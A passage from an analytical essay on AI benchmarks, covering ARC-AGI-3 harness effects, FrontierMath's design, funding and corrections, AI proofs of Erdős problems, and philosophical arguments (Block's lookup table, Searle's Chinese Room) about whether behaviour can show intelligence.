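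Chollet takes account of this in his reply to OpenAI, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He admits that comparisons between companies become less equal, but thinks this is acceptable if they report the settings and costs.

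The scores don't support the headline's claim that Sol beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, because Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% comes from the harder semi-private ones.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games using two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize reports the results at each level of reasoning effort in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

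| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

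The 99.9% is the best of six runs, but the worst was 96.7%, so picking the best made little difference. With the Standard harness, Astra's score depended much more on how long it reasoned. Its best score there was still above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, even though its games were probably harder than the ones used for that estimate.

One interpretation of the 37-point gap between the best scores is that ARC Prize removed a handicap. People in the test centre could remember their earlier thoughts without having to write them all down before each key press. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that deletes it tests them under conditions that are rare in normal use. The two settings contain no information about the games, and they also helped on games that OpenAI's developers had never seen, unlike the harness that worked on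 one game and failed on another.

One can also attribute the gap to help from OpenAI. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should succeed with the Standard harness, because that harness provides all the information needed to win and the model only has to decide what to keep. A person with severe amnesia might manage by keeping excellent notes. One could then argue that Astra is poor at choosing what to write down, and that OpenAI's software does part of this work for it. Outsiders also can't read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

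The first view is more convincing on whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, since remembering one's own reasoning is an ordinary part of learning and isn't a hint. But 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with another company's model, and it also reflects a real weakness. No setting can keep everything, so an assistant that works on a project for months will have to decide what to record.

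Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a third harness. It compares that score with Opus 5's official 30.16% and says the difference shows how much intelligence goes unused without a harness. The Strands agent could write and run programs, and produced 734 scripts. Strands Agents doesn't name the set of games it used, but it mentions 25 games, which is the size of the public set, and *Schema* (2026) confirms that outside researchers have access only to those. ARC Prize never reports scores on the public games on its official leaderboard, because developers can study those games beforehand. It has also released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying people's moves. The Strands result may well show that Opus 5 plays better with tools, but it can't show by how much on unseen games.

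### Fewer actions than people

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and an average of 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to keep their advantage, thinking that a machine might eventually win but would need far more exploration.

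Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and what it planned to do next. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it faces. Another lists, in order, three changes to make to the lengths of two mechanisms. Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew what each key did in the bucket game but never used that knowledge to make a plan. In a separate test with programming tools, Astra wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, added programs to handle combat and moving patrols as it met them, and checked its predictions against what happened.

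Memorisation and simple cues are unlikely to explain these results, because the games were hidden and a wrong theory wastes actions. Narrow optimisation is harder to exclude. OpenAI had more than five months between the launch of ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's release, and could have trained Astra on thousands of similar invented games. Nobody outside the company knows whether it did. ARC Prize's efforts to make the hidden games different would reduce the benefit of such training, but not necessarily remove it.

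The action count also measures only part of what Chollet's formula requires, because it covers the experience a player gains during the game but not the knowledge and experience the player already had. A person starts with a lifetime of handling objects and perhaps some video games, and Astra with training on more text than anyone could read. By ARC Prize's measure, Astra learns these games more efficiently than people, but whether it learns more efficiently overall depends on how one counts its training.

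The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The price of computation may fall quickly, so this gap is better evidence of current usefulness than of ability.

ARC Prize said at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, and it repeated this for Astra: "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Its position is consistent with its definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, since Astra has met that standard only for one family of small games.

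### What systems built for the test show

ARC Prize also runs competitions in which entrants build systems specifically for the puzzles. Its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets a target of 85% on the hidden puzzles within strict limits on computation. Nobody reached 85% in the 2024 or 2025 competitions, and the best entry in 2025 scored 24%.

On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85%. The AI researcher Yi-Chia Chen won the first grand prize with 91.25%, working with the Fields Model Initiative, a non-profit project in Austria. Her system ran without internet access and used open models, which anyone can download. ARC Prize had already decided to award the grand prize to the top scorer regardless of score, because 2026 was the last year for ARC-AGI-2, but Chen would have won under the old rule too. A year earlier, ARC Prize had said that the remaining gap in accuracy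 on such puzzles was mainly a matter of engineering, and the result supports this view.

Much smaller systems show more clearly that the puzzles can require little general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data in about four hours on one chip. ARC Prize's 2025 review covers two smaller networks, the Tiny Recursive Model and CompressARC. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program with no neural network that searches for the simplest combination of operations that reproduces the examples.

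| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognizant's model | 75 million | 76% | 17% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| AlexNot | none | not given | 13% |

None of these systems can hold a conversation. The table is only a rough comparison because they did not all take the same puzzles, and Cognizant and AlexNot used public ones. Still, Cognizant's 76% is about what o3 scored within the cost limit on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles two years earlier. A system designed for the format can therefore get that score without general ability. The steep drop from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 is typical of a narrow skill, because the format is the same and only the rules are harder.

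CompressARC is an awkward case for Chollet's theory. It starts with random weights and learns only from the puzzle it is solving, so it has almost as little experience as possible. By his formula, it might count as quite intelligent within its range, depending on how much of the solution its designer built into the network. The formula's result depends heavily on the range of tasks it averages over, and CompressARC's range is tiny.

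Chen's system is harder to classify than these because the open models it uses may have some general ability. Her team has published its method and code, so other researchers could remove the parts designed for ARC and measure how far the score falls.

These results weaken the argument from an ARC score to general ability, but more for some systems than for others. A pass is weak evidence of general ability in a system built for the puzzles, because we now know that such a system is likely to pass without it. If nobody prepared a general model for the puzzles, a pass is still strong evidence, since the model had no special design to help it. Most commercial models are somewhere in between, and their developers don't say how much ARC-like material they trained on.

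ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before a model came near its ceiling, ARC-AGI-2 less than a year and a half, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months. Models may be getting better at learning new things, or companies may be getting quicker at preparing for a famous test. The change of harness may also explain part of the speed on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize could estimate the harness's effect by running GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 with their reasoning retained, since both were trained before the full set of games existed. If they still scored close to zero, the improvement would have to come from later changes to the models.

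## FrontierMath: tests built from hard mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of several hundred mathematics problems. Unlike the ARC-AGI puzzles, which require almost no knowledge and are hard because they are unfamiliar, these problems are hard because they require deep mathematics. The designers accepted that models would have read the textbooks and practised on huge numbers of exercises. They bet that no model could still reach the answers without doing the mathematics.

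### How the problems work

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the first problems for *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). Each problem had to be new and unpublished, and a typical one takes a specialist hours or days. A program marks the answers, so each must be something it can compare with the key, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula. The answers are large or complicated enough that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right, and reviewers also looked for shortcuts. The six models tested at launch could write and run Python code, but none solved more than 2% of the problems.

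The problems come in four tiers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Professors and postdocs wrote the 50 original Tier 4 problems as short research projects. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's prediction that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

### A sample problem

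Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* publishes five examples with solutions. In one of the easier ones, the solver must count the possible lists of four 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, which are grids of numbers that represent transformations of a space. Applying any of the four twice must change nothing. Some pairs must give the same result in either order, and the other pairs must satisfy a more complicated rule. Lists that differ only by a change of coordinates count as one.

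The first step is to recognise that the rules describe the four ways to swap two neighbours in a row of five objects. Making the same swap twice changes nothing. Two swaps with no object in common give the same result in either order, and two that share an object obey the complicated rule. Each list of matrices therefore represents the shuffles of five objects.

By a standard theorem, every such representation splits into basic blocks. For five objects there are seven kinds of block, of sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The problem is then to count the ways to choose blocks, with repeats allowed, whose sizes add up to 1,000. For 4 by 4 matrices the answer would be 7, because there are five ways to combine the two kinds of size-1 block and two ways to use a single block of size 4. For 1,000, the answer is 625,243,878,951, computed with a short program.

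Nobody would guess that number. The hard part is recognising a well-known structure in an unfamiliar form, and the rest is textbook theory and computation. A clever person who had never studied this branch of algebra would have little chance, while a language model has probably read about it many times. Problems this deep prevent guessing, but wide knowledge helps far more with them than with ARC puzzles.

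The problem's wording is also flawed. Taken literally, it requires the first two matrices to satisfy the complicated rule in one order and the simple rule in the other, which is possible only if they are identical. The same is true of two more pairs, so all four matrices would have to be identical, and the answer would be 1,001. The published solution assumes that each pair satisfies just one of the rules, so a solver who followed the wording exactly would be marked wrong.

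### OpenAI's access to the answers

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It got that permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, with a claimed FrontierMath score of 25%.

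Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. In the discussion under the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a reader advised him to get the agreement in writing. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's reported score for o3 but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the held-out problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In April 2025, Epoch AI's own test gave o3 a lower score than OpenAI had claimed, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports. The two tests may have used different subsets of the problems, so the lower score doesn't prove a leak.

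Tier 4 gives a better test of memorisation, because OpenAI has the solutions to 28 of the tier's 48 private problems and Epoch AI holds out the other 20. If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should do better on the 28. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the opposite for GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%). The held-out problems may be easier, but the result is hard to reconcile with the model having memorised many of the answers. Anthropic has no access to the solutions, and its Claude Fable 5 later reached 88% on a corrected version of the tier, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

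### How people did

In 2025, Epoch AI held a competition at MIT for about forty subject experts and outstanding undergraduates. They worked in eight teams on 23 problems for four and a half hours, with internet access but no AI. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team solved 19% of the problems and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, a difference of less than one problem. Between them, the teams solved 35%, including every problem that o4-mini solved.

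The organisers chose problems that suited the participants, to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge. Even so, no team had experts in all four advanced subjects. Time was also short. Survey respondents spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, though FrontierMath problems can take days.

Epoch AI estimated the human baseline for the whole benchmark at 30% to 50%, after adjusting for the competition's different mix of difficulty. The adjustment is doubtful, because the same method predicts 37% for o4-mini, which scored 19%. The competition also included no Tier 4 problems, so it provides no human score to compare with the latest Tier 4 results. One person would probably do badly across the whole tier, since nobody specialises in every field it covers.

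### How o3-mini reached its answers

A right answer doesn't show how a model found it. In *Beyond benchmark scores* (Ho, Denain and Glazer, 2025), fourteen mathematicians read the reasoning o3-mini wrote on 29 attempts at FrontierMath problems, 13 of them successful. They agreed that the model was extremely knowledgeable. On about two thirds of the attempts, they gave it at least 3 out of 5 for finding relevant theorems. It often found them even when the problem's author had deliberately hidden which ones were needed, which takes more than recalling stored answers.

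Most of the correct answers came from sound work, but in a substantial minority the model skipped part of the work. In one case, it noticed a pattern, guessed the general rule and used it to get the right answer without trying to prove the rule. The guessproof design doesn't prevent this, because the model guesses only a step and then calculates the final number. Requiring a proof would have exposed the gap. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) raises the same concern about mathematics benchmarks that check only answers, however hard their problems are.

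The mathematicians also saw little creativity in the attempts, and found invented or misremembered facts in about 75% of them. One compared the model to a keen graduate student who can name many results but can't extend them. Another suggested that an olympiad problem for 14-year-olds might be harder for AI than an advanced calculation, because the olympiad problem needs a new idea. Within weeks, newer models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so this weakness did not last. The study covers one model, and what a model writes may not accurately show how it reached its answer.

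### Tier 4 from 6% to 98%

| Date | System | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% | original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | original |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 48% | original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected |

The first score comes from Wolf (2025), *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. AI co-mathematician is a system of AI agents meant to work alongside mathematicians. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, so the developers never saw them, but the system had no limit on computation. Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected set.

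Part of the jump between May and June came from repairing the test. At launch, second reviews of a sample of problems had suggested that about 1 in 20 contained errors. In 2026, Epoch AI used AI systems to check every problem, and people then reviewed the ones flagged. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 147 of the 350 FrontierMath problems, or 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 of these and removed the other 12. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed 7.

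Wrong answer keys probably made the old scores too low, as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified did. Digital Applied says the corrections raised all the models' scores but left their ranking much the same. Large-scale memorisation is also less likely, because a model that had learned the old answers would have lost marks when the keys changed. The review also provides some evidence of ability, since AI systems helped find errors that the original expert reviewers had missed.

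### Problems nobody had solved

With Tier 4 nearly exhausted, attention moved to open problems, which have no answer key. An early claim of success was wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

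Even when such a claim is true, it is hard to interpret, because companies announce successes but not failures, and rarely say how much they spent or how much mathematicians helped. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to fix this in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and important enough that a solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computation and 72 hours.

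GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and its total rose to 5.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
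| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets such as 3, 5, 6, 7, in which no two different selections of numbers have the same sum. Erdős wanted to know how small the largest number in such a set of n numbers can be. Doubling (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) gives a largest number that is 50% of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had got this down to about 22% for large sets, and Erdős conjectured that it could never go below some fixed percentage. Astra proved that it can go below any positive percentage if the set is large enough.

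The scores may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because translating a proof into Lean can be a huge job. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem the proof relied on. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI.

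### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group answers one of those problems, the model solved roughly one in eleven. But OpenAI hasn't published the problems the model failed to solve, and some mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the questions itself.

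Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results OpenAI published have Lean proofs. Lean can determine whether a proof is valid. A mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained when OpenAI announced ten earlier results.

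Human readers have to check the other manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The manuscripts are also hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and would have rejected it as a journal editor.

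The verified results are still enough to show that AI can solve open problems. The unverified ones matter more for estimating how often it can, and it would be a mistake to treat all 372 groups as established.

### New proofs from old techniques

Solving an open problem rules out recall of the answer, unless the solution was already in the literature but unnoticed, as happened in October 2025, or came from people's unpublished work. Two mathematicians allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas in its claimed solution of a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI denies this. Neither exception is likely for the five of Epoch AI's 68 problems that Astra solved. Experts had studied most of the 68 for decades, and Astra worked without internet access or human help.

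But a new proof can consist entirely of old techniques. Terence Tao attributes AI's success to "very mature theories and textbooks" in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he describes much of the current work as "throwing things at the wall to see what sticks". On this view, AI tries known methods faster and more persistently than people can, and sometimes one works.

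Astra's repeated attempts are evidence that it wasn't merely lucky. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt were one in three, the chance of six successes out of six would be one in 729. The six disproofs also used three distinct arguments. Yet Astra solved none of 56 other problems in 172 attempts. It can apparently solve a few of these problems reliably and most of them not at all. One wouldn't expect that from random search, but it would fit a system that succeeds only where existing techniques are enough.

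Bloom accepts that this is possible, since even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method. But human mathematicians also solve most problems by combining known ideas, so doing the same doesn't put AI below the ordinary research mathematician. The results aren't always minor, either. Quanta Magazine describes an AI proof that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and says related techniques had solved other important problems within days.

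The objection is stronger when AI is compared with the best mathematicians, who are admired for their questions and theories as much as for their proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to work out what his key intermediate results should say than to prove them. No version of FrontierMath tests this, because every problem is already stated. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who is joining Google DeepMind, expects AI to propose conjectures and useful definitions within a few years, according to Plus Magazine (2026). Checking that forecast would need a different kind of test.

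### From mathematics to other abilities

Skill at advanced mathematics is poor evidence that a machine can do nearly anything, a conclusion people once drew from skill at chess. A program can mark numerical answers and Lean proofs during training, so narrow optimisation is the most plausible rival explanation for a score like Astra's, though "narrow" here covers a large part of a difficult subject.

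Some of the skills o3-mini and Astra showed would be useful outside mathematics. Finding the relevant theorem among thousands is similar to finding the relevant precedent in law, and sustaining an argument for days without a mistake takes the kind of reliability that long projects in any field require. Such skills are most likely to carry over to programming, where tests can check much of the work. But Astra, which solved nearly all of Tier 4, scored far lower on AutomationBench's office workflows. The two scores aren't on a common scale, but a person who could do research in a dozen branches of mathematics could probably manage most routine office work.

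A low success rate can also matter more outside mathematics. Astra proved problem 571 in one of three attempts, and the two failures did no harm because Lean rejected anything that wasn't a proof. A doctor who chose the right treatment one time in three would be dangerous, because nothing could reliably rule out the wrong treatments before patients received them.

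## Whether behaviour alone can show intelligence

Someone could accept every score described so far, and the new proofs, and still say that no behaviour can show that a machine is intelligent. Alan Turing took the opposite view in 1950, when he proposed a conversation test to replace the question of whether machines can think. He admitted that a machine might think in a way that made it bad at imitating people, so failing the test would prove little. But he said this objection wouldn't matter if a machine passed.

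When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, judges took it for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people, according to an article by Erika Johnson for the University of California.

One weakness of Turing's test is that it depends on the judges. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The philosopher Ned Block tells this story in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), and adds that judges can also be too strict and may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style. He therefore removed the judge and considered a stronger version of Turing's idea, in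 which intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks, and then described a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence.

### Block's lookup table

Block's programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies all make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. The programmers could give the machine a consistent personality by writing the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

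The machine would sound sensible whatever the judge typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun as a reply to exactly that conversation. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, but he doesn't require the system to work as people do. If Martians wrote for our journals and traded with us, he says, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because psychologists found that their minds worked differently.

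### The size of the table

Suppose a language has 10,000 words and an exchange is 50 words long. With 10,000 choices for each word, the number of possible exchanges is

10,000⁵⁰ = (10⁴)⁵⁰ = 10²⁰⁰

Most possible 50-word exchanges are gibberish, so counting them all gives too high a figure for a table of sensible ones. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10⁵⁰ exchanges, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. For exchanges of 200 words, the total would be 10²⁰⁰, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's own rough estimate for an hour's conversation is 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

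Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. This is a good reply to anyone who defines intelligence as a capacity for sensible conversation, because one imaginable exception refutes a definition. It matters less when the question is what a real model's score is evidence of. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested adding to the definition that the system must respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. Block answered that this gives up the behaviourist position, because it restricts what happens inside the system. He was right, but the change gives up very little of that position, because anyone can check how big a model is without knowing how it works.

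A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, but there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers. The model couldn't store all the sums, so to add any pair correctly it would need a procedure that also works on pairs missing from its training data. The same is true of conversation, because there are far more possible conversations than pairs of numbers.

A model's size rules out the full table, but this doesn't show that its procedure is intelligent. The model could still rely on shortcuts or narrow skills, which take up little space. ELIZA was a tiny program, and a pocket calculator can add numbers it has never been given before. Block himself suggested that a modest stock of stored conversations, combined with tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as an ordinary person who gets bored and stops listening.

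The philosopher Tim Maudlin goes further in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He says language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good output without being bigger than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Block's table shows that good behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, but behaviour can still be evidence of it. A machine that nobody could build doesn't raise the probability that a real system would pass a test without intelligence, so it doesn't change the likelihood ratio.

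### Searle's Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes back other characters, which readers of Chinese take for the answers of a native speaker. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because the man does everything a computer would do and still doesn't understand Chinese.

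The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the system, like a single region of a brain, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But the same disagreement may then arise about what happens in his head. Asked his favourite food, he might say steak in English and noodles in Chinese, without knowing that he had said noodles. A defender of the systems reply can say that he is now running a second mind whose opinions he doesn't share. Searle thought this absurd, and neither side has an experiment that would convince the other.

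Block's table raises a problem about intelligence, while the Chinese Room raises one about understanding, meaning a grasp of what words are about. The table seems stupid because it only looks things up, so the objection wouldn't apply to a machine that worked out its replies. Searle's rule book can be arbitrarily sophisticated, and could include methods for planning and for proving theorems. One could therefore accept that the room is good at solving problems, which is the kind of intelligence most benchmarks are meant to measure, but deny that it understands anything. Block rejects Searle's general conclusion. He thinks some systems that manipulate symbols in this way are intelligent, provided their internal states affect one another much as ours do.

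### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a defence of Turing's position by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. They use a common definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". By their standard, a system must perform strongly in many fields, but it need not be perfect or work the way humans do.

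Some argue that we judge whether a person understands by talking to her and seeing which problems she can solve, not by looking inside her head. We infer that she has general intelligence because that best explains what she does. No single test decides the matter, but the evidence accumulates. They conclude that the leading language models have general intelligence too, because we now have more such evidence for them than we ask for from most people. The argument from a saturated benchmark has the same form, but this one is stronger because it uses a system's whole record, and leaked answers to one test can't explain success across that record.

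Johnson describes the three tiers into which they sort the evidence.

| Tier | What it includes | Have the best models reached it, according to the article? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | basic literacy, adequate conversation | yes |
| Expert | olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | yes |
| Superhuman | revolutionary scientific discoveries | not required, since few people reach it |

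The weakest part of the expert tier is practical reasoning. Several leading models of 2026 gave worse advice than people on the paired questions about car washes and couches, though mostly by small margins. The mathematical part has become stronger since the article appeared, because Astra has settled open problems that specialists had failed to solve.

One objection that Chen and colleagues also answer is that models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine text they have seen without understanding it and so must fail on truly new problems. Models have since solved new problems, so the prediction was wrong. The article adds that human intelligence might itself be a sophisticated parrot, a sentence quoted in Sciencibility's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). This answer is weaker because it gives no reason to rate the models more highly.

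Some critics fall back on the claim that models only interpolate between training examples. A researcher in the discussion in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) replies that this is hard even to define for a large model, because its inputs can vary in so many ways that almost any new prompt lies outside the range of the training examples. He thinks it is more useful to ask which procedures a model has learned, and to check by intervening on its internal workings.

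Another objection is that models lack a world model, an internal representation of how things work. Chen and colleagues answer that having one "requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". By this definition, someone who knows that a candle will go out under a jar has a small part of a world model. Anyone can test for this ability, but a system may have it for some changes of circumstance and lack it for others. Vafa's network predicted the orbits of new planets but got the forces on them wrong. Ali Hasan, commenting on the Daily Nous post, notes that the answer also ignores Searle's Chinese room argument. The man in the room could correctly answer Chinese questions about candles and jars without knowing what he had been asked.

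Children learn a language from far less text than a model needs, and critics take this as a sign that models lack intelligence. Chen and colleagues argue that slow learning doesn't imply less intelligence, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who reached it in a year. But this example only shows that the two have equal skill. Most people would say the faster learner had more talent for chess, and on Chollet's definition that difference is what intelligence is. A better answer to the critics would point to how quickly a trained model picks up something new, as Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

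### What critics say about mechanism

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer online version of their short reply in *Nature*, the psychologist Gary Marcus and his colleagues Quattrociocchi and Capraro argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, including ones they had never seen, but nobody concludes from this that pigeons can reason flexibly about people.

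Their modern example is a study of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to answer confidently even when the input included a statement that the evidence was uncertain.

This difference is real and important, but the researchers found it by observing behaviour, comparing confidence and reasons as well as final ratings. Similarly, we know the limits of a pigeon's skill because pigeons fail at other tasks. The examples therefore support wider testing, but not the stronger claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that similar behaviour alone gives no insight into whether a system can judge well or correct its errors. Their appeal to the original meaning of AGI is also a difficulty for them, because the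 definition they cite, by Legg and Hutter, counts only how well an agent achieves its goals and ignores mechanism.

Maudlin, whose objection is more careful, accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour but says the inference must take all the available information into account. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but a glance would not be enough if she knew that many people had spent years making imitation fruit. We know that engineers built language models to produce humanlike text, so such text is weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person or an evolved silicon-based alien. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, likewise calls it circular to judge a system by the same tests that its engineers used to build it.

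The objection greatly weakens the Turing test as evidence, because we would expect a system trained on human writing to converse fluently whether or not it is intelligent. It weakens other evidence less when imitation can't easily produce that evidence. The shopper could still plant a seed from the fruit to see whether it grew, a test that a maker of imitation fruit hasn't prepared for. When Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture about sets of numbers, it had no human disproof to imitate, and a computer checked every step. Developers also now train models by rewarding correct answers as well as humanlike ones. Imitation therefore explains less of what models do, though narrow optimisation becomes a more likely explanation.

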